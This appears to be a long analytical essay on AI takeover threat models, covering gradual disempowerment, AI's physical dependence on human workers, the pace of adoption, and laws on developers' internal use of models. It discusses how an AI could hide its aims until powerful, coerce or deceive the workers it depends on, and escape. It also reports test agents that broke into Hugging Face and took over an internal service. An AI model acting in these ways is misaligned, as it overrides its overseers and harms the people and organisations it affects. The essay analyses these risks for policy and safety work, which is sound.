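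In the civil service, AI that wrote every briefing and drafted every law could steer ministers without their knowledge. Voters could still replace the ministers, and the new ministers could hire human advisers if they realised they needed to.

Automating several of these institutions together would be more dangerous than automating any one of them. Workers have influence only if they can safely refuse to work and know when they should. Automated police and armed forces could make a strike too risky, while AI in the media and civil service kept people from learning that they had a reason to strike. People would go on working, as they have under many tyrannies, but there would be no human guards who might change sides. Humanity could then be disempowered even if most farms, factories and hospitals used no AI.

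But this would no longer be the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It would be closer to a coup, because a person or an AI would have to control a population that still had the means to resist. It would also be less secure, because the people who maintained the electricity grid could cut off the machines guarding them. In general, the fewer jobs AI has taken over, the more effort it takes to keep people powerless.

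*The Veto Variable* (2026) challenges the idea that gradual disempowerment needs many competing AI systems. It argues that a single AI agent could leave humans with authority in name only, even if its goal included their welfare, because the possibility of a human override is a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal. The argument concerns the agent's incentives and doesn't explain how the agent would become powerful enough to act on them. A single agent could also be widely deployed, for example if it ran an entire government.

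For humanity to lose control gradually, AI would have to do most of the work in many sectors. Millions of copies of an AI inside one company wouldn't be enough, nor would a chatbot that everybody could use, because society would still depend on human workers.

Gradual disempowerment needs wide deployment, but other routes to takeover may not. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 turns against its developer without waiting for people to become unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues present gradual disempowerment as an alternative to sudden takeover, not as proof that sudden takeover can't happen. One co-author worries about gradual disempowerment partly because it could make a sudden takeover more likely. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk about factors that make the danger worse, Christiano agreed with a listener that people would have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there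 were fewer of them. But he thought some risk would remain even if almost all the factors he listed were absent.

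## The objection from physical dependence and slow adoption

Humanity can't lose control gradually while society depends on human workers. Some people go further and doubt that AI could take over by any route while it needs humans for electricity, chips and repairs. Others expect organisations to adopt AI so slowly, and limit it so carefully, that it won't hold much power for decades. If either group is right, limited deployment protects people even from a capable and hostile AI.

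### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its researchers tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined three possible means of killing everyone: nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate interference with the climate).

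This test is hard to pass because it requires everyone to die. If a disease killed 99.99% of eight billion people, 800,000 would survive. A nuclear war would have to kill people thousands of miles from any target, through fallout or failed harvests.

The researchers considered geoengineering the most serious of the three threats, calling it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis" in a passage quoted by The Sociable, a technology news site. Somebody could manufacture gases that warmed the planet until it was too hot to live on. However, the researchers couldn't see what AI would contribute. They thought extinction was implausible in all three cases unless somebody deliberately tried to cause it, though they noted that a capable attacker might combine several methods.

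They concluded that an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, links to key physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade people to help or to hide its actions from them. The second and third are closely related to deployment. People create physical links when they let AI run factories or weapons, although an AI might also hack its way in. An AI also couldn't outlast its maintainers for long unless machines could do the maintainers' work.

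Michael Vermeer, the study's first author, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible dangers than AI. His study gives that view some support on extinction, but it didn't cover what an AI would need to take power from people who stayed alive.

### Killing everyone and taking power

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, argues that an AI would gain control first and could kill people later. It might order one part of the population to kill another, or invent a reason for a few people to build weapons. Governments in control have carried out genocides with simple technology, and an AI that had taken over would not need to act quickly.

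The reply assumes that an AI could gain control, which is the point in dispute. But it shows that the survivors in RAND's scenario offer little protection against a takeover, because the 800,000 people left by the hypothetical disease could not win back control of the world. The AI would also have lost nearly everyone who kept its servers running. An AI that still depends on people would therefore probably destroy itself by killing most of them, but if it ruled them instead, it would keep the workers it needs.

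| What an AI would need | To kill everyone | To rule people who are still alive |
|---|---|---|
| A way to reach every person | Yes | No |
| Machines that can do all essential work | Yes, before the last workers die | No, as long as people keep working |
| Obedient human workers | Only until the machines are ready | Yes, unless it has machines |
| Police or soldiers, human or robotic | Perhaps | Almost certainly |

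Ajeya Cotra draws the same distinction on Planned Obsolescence. AI systems would have to be able to survive without humans before wiping them out, or they would destroy themselves too. But she thinks they could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on humans for key physical tasks. Human rulers have likewise always relied on other people for physical work, such as growing food.

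The comparison with kings also shows that such a ruler would be vulnerable to strikes. A strike would affect an AI quickly, because the backup generators at a data centre usually have fuel for a few days at most. To stay in power, the AI would have to stop the staff of power stations and chip factories from acting together. It could pay them well, threaten them, or keep them from learning who their employer was. If it had human allies, as Cortés did, it could also use them to guard the other workers. All of this is possible, but it would take far more than a few programs on a server.

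### How many people AI systems still need

Cotra calls a population of AI systems "self-sufficient" if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. The population includes its physical equipment, meaning the chips, the power plants and the robots that build and repair them. At first, robots would have to keep the electricity on. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips and put up buildings to hold them. Eventually the AI systems would have to find new materials and invent new technology.

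By this definition, self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might know how to run a power station but have no robots there. But Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would hold up automation inside the AI industry for more than a couple of years, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra debated the timing with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

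Lee bases this on how slowly earlier robots spread. Around 2020 he wrote about small wheeled robots that delivered lunch on a university campus, and expected them to be everywhere soon. They worked well and needed no great breakthrough, but six years later they still weren't common. Waymo's driverless cars also work, but the company still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

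He also doubts that AI systems would know enough. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who look after particular machines. Cotra answers that companies would already have trained AI on those jobs, because the work is valuable, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. The first answer requires AI to have been deployed in chip factories beforehand. The second doesn't, but the AI's existing factories would have to last until it had learned enough.

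The number of people AI systems can't do without is a more useful measure of whether a takeover is possible. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions. If the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced people could keep the AI systems running against everyone else's wishes. Lee doubts that it will fall so far, because the remaining jobs are scattered. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the other 1%.

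Thirty million people would be only about 0.6% of the world's working-age population. An AI that commanded them still couldn't ignore the other 99.4%, because the 30 million would need food, roads and hospitals that other people provide. Asterisk's editor, Clara Collier, raised a similar difficulty when she asked how anyone could separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy.

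Lee, the sceptic in this debate, accepts that an AI could direct a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, and so before the AI was self-sufficient. But he doesn't think people would put up with it. His objection is therefore about human obedience, which AI-assisted coups also depend on.

### How fast robots could replace them

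Cotra told Lee that companies were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though the robots weren't very useful. She thinks they mainly lack good enough software, in which case better AI could improve them quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too. People can feel how hard they are gripping, and their skin heals. A robot isn't worth buying if it has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out.

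A rough calculation shows how much the wear matters. Suppose that factories make 10,000 useful robots in the first year and double their output every year. If no robot ever wears out, the total after *n* years is:

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The table also shows what happens if people have to replace each robot after a year or a week.

| How long a robot lasts | A million robots at work | 100 million robots at work |
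|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 7th year | 14th year |
| One year | 8th year | 15th year |
| One week | 14th year | 20th year |

Robots that last a year delay each total by only one year, because most robots in a fast-growing population are new. Robots that last a week delay the first million by seven years, and factories would have to make 52 million a year to keep that million at work, which is more than half the world's annual vehicle production. Lee's concern about repairs is therefore a good one if robots are very fragile, but it matters much less once they can last a year. He estimates that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion cheap, reliable robots would take 10 to 20 years, which fits the first two rows fairly well.

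Other forecasters expect output to grow much faster than this. According to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, Kokotajlo thinks superintelligent systems would pour resources into robotics and could create a robot economy within months, partly by converting car factories. The factories in *AI 2027* make a million robots a month, which is 1,200 times the rate of 10,000 a year assumed here, or just over ten doublings. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* describes a world in which AI solves the problem of controlling robots and companies rush to build billions of them.

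In these faster scenarios, people want the robots and help to build them. An AI hiding from humans would struggle to convert a car industry to making robots without anyone noticing, though it wouldn't have to hide if the robots were profitable. RAND has warned in a separate paper that combining very general AI with agile robots could increase risks to national security, although the benefits of advanced robots probably outweigh the risks. A robot army would clearly count as wide deployment, and any takeover that relied on one would need it in place before the takeover was complete.

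An AI might not need robots if it invented something better. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that might take decades even for very intelligent AI. Nobody has evidence either way, but if Cotra is right, a narrowly deployed AI with access to one good laboratory could stop depending on people without a visible build-up of factories.

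In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones of automation. Today, if people stopped working in any major sector, its output would fall by 100%, because machines such as tractors still need people to run them. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could produce something, however little. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would do more harm than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now makes the AI play worse.

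She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. The production of chips, power and everything else that AI runs on would reach these stages later, because people or AI systems would have to deploy AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to operate. By the time production reached supremacy, she thinks, every country would rely on an automated army, and AI could take over easily.

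If the milestones come in that order, there will be a period when AI is far better than people at research but still can't maintain a power station. Physical dependence protects people most in that period, mainly at the overpowering stage, when they could refuse to keep the AI running. It gives almost no protection at the start, because the developer supplies the electricity and repairs. During the growth stage, it would slow down an escaped AI, but an AI that stayed with its developer could let people build what it needed.

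### From invention to everyday use

People could stay indispensable for much longer if organisations were slow to adopt AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predict slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to change the world over decades, as a tool that people can keep under control.

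*AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws, habits and ways of organising work. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives the example of a language model that becomes a code editor, which individuals then use to make simple apps.

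Each stage takes time. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from installing electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and then changed how they hired, trained and managed their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are most serious. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis. The game-playing system AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they couldn't safely learn by trial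 and error on the road.

### Why organisations might limit AI's power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely. People who worry about superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can stop a very capable AI from gaining power, so they try to make sure it has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power.

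They think organisations have good reasons to do this. A company doesn't give a system important decisions until it has done well at less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Carelessness can also be bad for business. Cruise, a self-driving car company that took more risks than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

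The controls they recommend mostly come from ordinary engineering. A system should have access only to what its task requires, and a circuit breaker should stop it if it passes a set limit, as stock exchanges stop trading after a sudden crash. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without looking. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it.

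In the terms used by Stix and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep AI's access and permissions narrow wherever criticality is high. Their case is persuasive for an AI that makes obvious mistakes, but weaker for one that behaves well until it has enough power, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, because such a system would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, not that the risk is small.

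They are optimistic about control partly because they predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response on LessWrong, lists their predictions about persuasion and forecasting among those that events have disproved or soon will. Even if the prediction about persuasion is right, it may offer little reassurance here, because an AI that wanted someone to rent servers or guard a building could offer good wages, and that person might never know that the work was against their interests.

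A larger gap in the essay is that it leaves out military AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say the subject involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. That is reasonable in an essay mainly about the economy, but a few thousand robots in the wrong part of an army could matter more to a takeover than all the AI in a country's offices.

### Adoption up to 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's figures show how misleading a count of users can be. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If those users worked typical hours, the average for each would be:

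0.5% ÷ 40% = 1.25% of working time, or half an hour in a 40-hour week

3.5% ÷ 40% = 8.75% of working time, or three and a half hours

A 2025 guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology points out that a company can release a product to hundreds of millions of people at once but can't make them use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Most American doctors reported using AI, but many used it for jobs such as typing up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

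AI adoption was still uneven in 2026. By Bengio and colleagues' figures, reported use in the American information sector was more than ten times as high as in construction or farming. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the journalist Derek Thompson's summary that economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect all of this from an ordinary new technology.

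AI companies are a major exception to slow adoption. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude went from leading almost none of the company's research to leading about a quarter of it in six months. Anthropic didn't have to wait for outside customers to change their habits, because it was adopting its own system. Stix and colleagues count AI research among the highest-stakes uses of AI, so this speed is hard to reconcile with the prediction that high-stakes uses will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep overseeing AI, and they could reply that people still supervised and approved this work. But people at Anthropic review only a tiny fraction of what its agents do, which is far less than the careful oversight Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

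OpenAI's behaviour around the Hugging Face breach is also mixed evidence. It resumed testing after agents had taken over one of its internal services, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's paperclip example would suggest an immediate shutdown. It did stop the tests and rebuild its systems after the breach became public.

### Whether the economy would give a warning

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI might take over before economic growth speeds up at all, and that people could lose the chance to prevent a takeover even earlier. Economic statistics might then fail to show the danger coming, as they should if AI has to spread through the economy before it becomes dangerous. Many researchers had used economic growth to describe AI progress. Cotra, for example, had defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten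 times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI inside one company does research worth $100 billion a year in a world economy of $100 trillion. Even if economic statistics captured all of that value, measured output would be only 0.1% higher, too small a change to notice among ordinary fluctuations. The statistics probably wouldn't capture it all, because national accounts usually value a company's in-house research at its cost. If the AI found a way to improve itself for the price of some electricity, the discovery would barely register in the accounts.

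World output figures are also a poor guide if one country is far ahead. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agreed with a reader that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure, since growth would presumably speed up there first. He thought most of his argument would still hold.

His later scenario only partly fits the argument. When humans lose their last good chance in *AI 2027*, in December 2027, the robot factories that transform the economy don't exist yet. But AI has already taken over many remote jobs, so people would have seen large changes in the job market. The story therefore suggests that the economy would give some warning, though not of what was happening inside OpenBrain.

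Narayanan and Kapoor don't reply to this post directly, but their 2025 guide answers the same kind of argument. They say that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Even an AI that could improve itself would still face external limits, such as regulations, a lack of access to equipment, and experiments that take time. For this reason, they don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, although they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it.

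The outside limits are real, but not all of them depend on slow adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their later essay that attackers can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same is true of an AI system that attacks on its own initiative. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had deployed them. This incident also counts against the claim that risks arise only from deployment.

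For such cases, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Programs that search for security flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders have used them to make software safer overall. The breach partly supports this argument, because Hugging Face detected the attack itself and cut off the last of the agents. Still, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that schools, hospitals and power grids are often poorly defended, and think governments have done too little about it.

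Slow adoption therefore protects people mainly at the growth stage, against an AI that gains power because people give it more to do. Agent-5 gets its factories and weapons this way, and would wait much longer for them if governments and companies adopted AI as slowly as they adopted electricity. Slow adoption doesn't hold back an AI that steals money and computing power, and at the start stage an AI needs only its own developer to adopt it. By the overpowering stage, the speed of adoption in most of the economy matters less than the speed in a few places, especially the armed forces.

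## Limiting deployment as a safeguard

If a takeover attempt could start inside one company, keeping AI from spreading through the economy wouldn't be enough to prevent it. Limits on deployment might still help, depending on what they limit. Developers can withhold a dangerous model or release AI in small steps, and governments can regulate what companies do with models the public can't use.

### Withholding a model from the public

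In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) names constrained deployment as one of four factors that affect whether misaligned AI would end up in control. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) The other factors are how fast AI develops, how transparent AI systems are, and how well humans coordinate politically and economically.

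A developer can constrain deployment by running a model only on secure servers, letting few people use it, or allowing it only to answer questions. A developer may apply some of these limits without the others. For example, a company may refuse to sell a model because it is too dangerous, but let the same model write and run code on the company's own machines.

In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, and Anthropic thought that making it widely available would speed up attacks on major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's own staff had been able to use an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement.

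A restriction like this makes it harder for criminals to use the model, and gives defenders time to repair the flaws the model finds. It also makes it harder for competitors to copy the model by training their own on its answers. In the Sable story, the AI got out through a consumer product, and this restriction would have closed that route.

Other risks remain even without a release, because the developer is still using the model. Internal models often have access to training systems, security controls and private code that customers' copies would not. Employees may also use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Delaney and colleagues worry that a misaligned model, or an employee with bad intentions, could sabotage AI research, help to carry out an attack, or copy the model's weights out of the company.

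Withholding a model also means fewer people examine it. When a company releases a model, users, journalists and independent researchers find faults, and the company often fixes them. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that nobody outside the company can check an internal model for faults, even though the company may use it to build models it later releases.

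The period of purely internal use is often short. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for about six months, but METR estimated in early 2026 that companies' best internal models were on average only about two months ahead of public ones. That is a small lead over competitors, but AI agents can do a great deal of work in a day, so two months is a long time for them.

### Whether companies will keep their best models

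Companies may withhold models for reasons unrelated to safety. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most worked, or had worked, at leading AI companies or universities. The interviewers asked whether companies would release models that could contribute meaningfully to developing the most advanced AI. Of the 20 who clearly answered, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected them to release the models, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances.

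The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a company wouldn't want to help its competitors. Researchers also mentioned the shortage of compute. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, customers would have to pay ten times the cost of the compute for selling access to be as valuable as using the model internally.

Those who expected companies to release their models mostly cited financial pressure. A startup founder said that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that investors want to see growing revenue. Some researchers thought companies would avoid choosing between releasing and withholding a model by selling weaker versions and keeping the full model for themselves.

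These proportions are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, deliberately looked for those with different views on automated AI research, and used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The reasons people gave are more informative than the numbers. If the ten are right, companies will normally restrict the release of their models because the models are too useful to share. People outside a company would find it hard to tell whether it was restricting a model for this reason or out of caution.

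### The case for gradual release

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for releasing increasingly powerful systems and learning from how people used them. A gradual transition would give people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and make rules while the stakes were still fairly low. Developers could correct mistakes in weaker systems and would less often have only "one shot to get it right".

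Limiting deployment would help prevent a takeover if misaligned behaviour appeared in weak systems before strong ones. It would help less against a system like Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which hides its aims until it can act on them. Releasing AI widely also adds AI systems that work for humans, but they protect people only if most of them wouldn't join a revolt.

The company also had an argument about unused compute. Many people there thought it would be safest to reach AGI soon and then improve it slowly. If developers waited, chip makers would keep producing hardware, and the first company to start again could use this stock of unused hardware, often called a "compute overhang", to make a sudden jump in capability.

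Suppose that the hardware available for training doubles every year. A developer that trains a new model each year doubles its compute each time. If it stops for three years while the hardware keeps growing, its next model can use:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as much compute

People would then have to adapt to one large improvement instead of three smaller ones. The developer could also run eight times as many copies of a model of the same size. Karnofsky's "dry tinder" is the same hardware, viewed as a resource for an escaped AI.

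The concern that a pause would let unused hardware build up, making the eventual jump in AI capabilities larger, is an argument for continuing to train models, not for releasing them. A company could use all of its new hardware for training and keep every model internal. Releasing a model might even increase the supply of hardware, because the revenue pays for more chips. A halt that also covered chip production would leave less hardware unused. Even if waiting made the eventual jump larger, the delay might be worth it if researchers used the time to learn how to control AI.

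### Misuse and competition

Releasing a model also gives dangerous abilities to people who want to misuse them. A company that offers a model through its own website can withdraw it, but once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall every copy. Each release also shows competitors what is possible and may push them to release their own models before testing them properly.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that releasing its AI systems could empower malicious people and accelerate an unsafe race. It said it would change its plans if the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, but didn't say how it would tell when they did. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, compares the statement to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

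Withholding a model and releasing it gradually can be parts of the same policy. In 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the full one to generate deceptive or abusive text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company later called this "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed, saying that GPT-2's release had already followed the gradual approach OpenAI now recommends.

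A larger weakness is that limiting public release does not prevent harm from models a company uses internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 ran on versions of OpenAI's AI that no customer could use. Gradual release gives people experience with a company's products, but the models its staff use may behave differently. OpenAI published a detailed account that helped others learn from the breach, but only after the damage was done.

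The difference between limiting product releases and limiting internal use may grow. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. It also supports an organisation that could help the world slow the development of leading AI when necessary. Releasing products in small steps wouldn't make the automation of OpenAI's own research gradual. That would require limits on internal use.

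### What laws require before release

As of December 2026, the main laws on the most capable models still focus on release, though some of their rules apply before it. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties since August 2025 on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A code of practice sets out in detail how companies that sign it can comply. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is in force, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

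The table shows the rules for the largest developers and, in the EU, for models that could do harm on a large scale.

| Stage | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | A detailed report on the model to the EU's AI Office | A public transparency report | A public transparency report |
| Before internal use | Risk assessment throughout the model's life, if the Act covers it | A review of risks and precautions before "extensive" internal use | The same review |
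| During internal use | A new assessment if the model changes materially | A confidential summary of risks, usually every three months | The same summary |
| After a serious incident | A report within 2 to 15 days | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | A report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

The two state laws have nearly identical rules on internal use. Developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight while the company is using it. But neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, as Delaney and colleagues point out, so a developer could comply with a weak one.

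The laws differ more in how officials would learn about a problem. Unlike California, New York requires large developers to register with the state and renew their registration every two years. California protects employees who work on serious risks if they report concerns, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law. That law also covers only models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in the state.

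### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper think companies could use powerful models internally without much oversight even under these laws, partly because the laws' scope is unclear. California and New York require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively", but neither defines the word. Anthropic's use of 30,000 research agents would presumably count. A model used by only a few employees might not, even though such a model was behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

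The rules also suit products that change in distinct steps, but internal systems can change daily. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it on new data and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. The EU's code requires a new assessment after material changes, but the company judges which changes are material. The state laws also let each company choose what counts as a substantial change.

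The third gap is that governments know very little about internal systems. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for example, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which developer to ask. Its main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving outsiders access to a model. A company could therefore ignore the law for years without anyone noticing, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

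The quarterly summaries in California and New York solve only part of this problem. Officials receive the company's conclusions without the evidence behind them, and neither law gives them a way to check those conclusions. Deadlines for reporting incidents help only once the company knows what has happened, and OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it ended. By contrast, inspectors at American nuclear plants work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

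Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as work the company relies on or tasks that involve sensitive infrastructure. This would cover a dangerous research agent whatever the company called it, but officials would still depend on the company's description of what the agent does. They could more easily check a rule that applied once a company had used a set amount of compute to run a model. But compute would be a crude measure of danger, because it doesn't reflect what an agent has permission to do.

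### Whether the EU Act covers internal use

Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act applies to models that a company uses only internally, but finds the arguments for coverage stronger.

The EU AI Act applies when a provider puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that lets its staff in Paris use an internal coding agent would seem to meet this definition. The Act also covers systems outside the EU if people use their output in the EU. An American company might therefore come under the Act if it shared research done by its AI in California with staff in the EU.

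General-purpose models are harder to classify, because the Act applies to them only when a company places them on the market. But under one of the Act's recitals (introductory passages that help courts interpret it), a company's own model counts as being on the market if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Research agents need tools, permissions and computing power, so a company would almost always have to build its model into a larger system to use it as one.

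But under the same recital, the duties for models don't apply to "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this only in a footnote, although it may be the best argument for the other side. A company could say that its research agents are an internal process. Regulators could reply that the agents are essential to its next product, especially if they write most of the code. The answer might depend on how directly an agent's work contributed to something the company sold.

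The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because another recital distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. He draws an analogy to EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as controlled work with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Under this analogy, a small model that a company trained to study deception might be exempt, but a system for improving its commercial models would not be. He admits that scale is an imperfect test, since some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

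Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a system goes into service. This might exclude tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That could depend on whether employees had already been using the model for ordinary work, and on whether the Act covered the company's activities in that location.

Kwon and Casper also think that the Act covers most models that companies use internally, but they rely heavily on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, so this isn't independent support. There is also a practical argument for coverage. If the Act covered internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on general-purpose ones, it would regulate the weaker systems and exempt the stronger. That would be strange for a law about risk, but laws sometimes do have strange results, and a court might decide that only legislators could correct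 this one.

Even if the Act applies, officials may learn little about an internal model. Kwon and Casper note that the code requires the detailed model report only when a company places a model on the market. Before then, the AI Office would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. The company might owe the full report much earlier if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, which is legally disputed.

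### Reports on internal use

Delaney and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a standard report that companies could use under all three sets of rules. It would include a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the company's internal use of a model is acceptably safe. The argument would cover means (whether the model could do serious harm without anyone noticing), motive (whether it would be inclined to) and opportunity (whether its access and permissions would give it the chance). The company would answer the same questions about employees who might misuse or steal the model.

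Limits on deployment mostly reduce an AI's opportunity to do harm. Delaney and colleagues expect evidence about motive to matter most in the long run, because very capable models that companies use throughout their work may have both the means and the opportunity. They consider controls alone a fragile way to restrain a powerful misaligned model.

A company would consider writing a new report when it began using a system riskier than any it had released. The system might be riskier because it was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or had been through training that made misalignment harder to rule out. If the previous safety case no longer held, the company would have 14 days to send an update. Otherwise it would report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one.

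The proposal is more specific than the state laws, but it treats the addition of a single tool as a minor change, although one tool can let an agent rent servers or move money. The EU's code is stricter, since it lists access to additional tools as a possible reason to update a model report. Delaney and colleagues also ask companies to show only that internal use isn't meaningfully riskier than AI the public can already get. This test would become easier to pass as public AI became more dangerous.

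Almost all the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues favoured measures that make AI development more transparent. They were divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One researcher said that the more concrete a limit is, the less closely it matches the danger people are worried about. For example, a system could score below a chosen limit on a test and still be able to speed up AI research dramatically.

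But reports don't prevent a company from taking a risk that it has honestly described. Kwon and Casper suggest fines proportional to a company's revenue, or a ban on releasing products until it has corrected its internal practices. Companies that depend on sales would take such a ban seriously, but a company that planned to keep its best model internal would have less to lose.

### Limits on copies, access and authority

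A limit on the number of AI copies is most useful against an escaped AI that needs a large workforce, and against gradual disempowerment. It does little against a single agent that controls a critical system. It can also leave idle chips that an escaped AI could use, unless governments track them.

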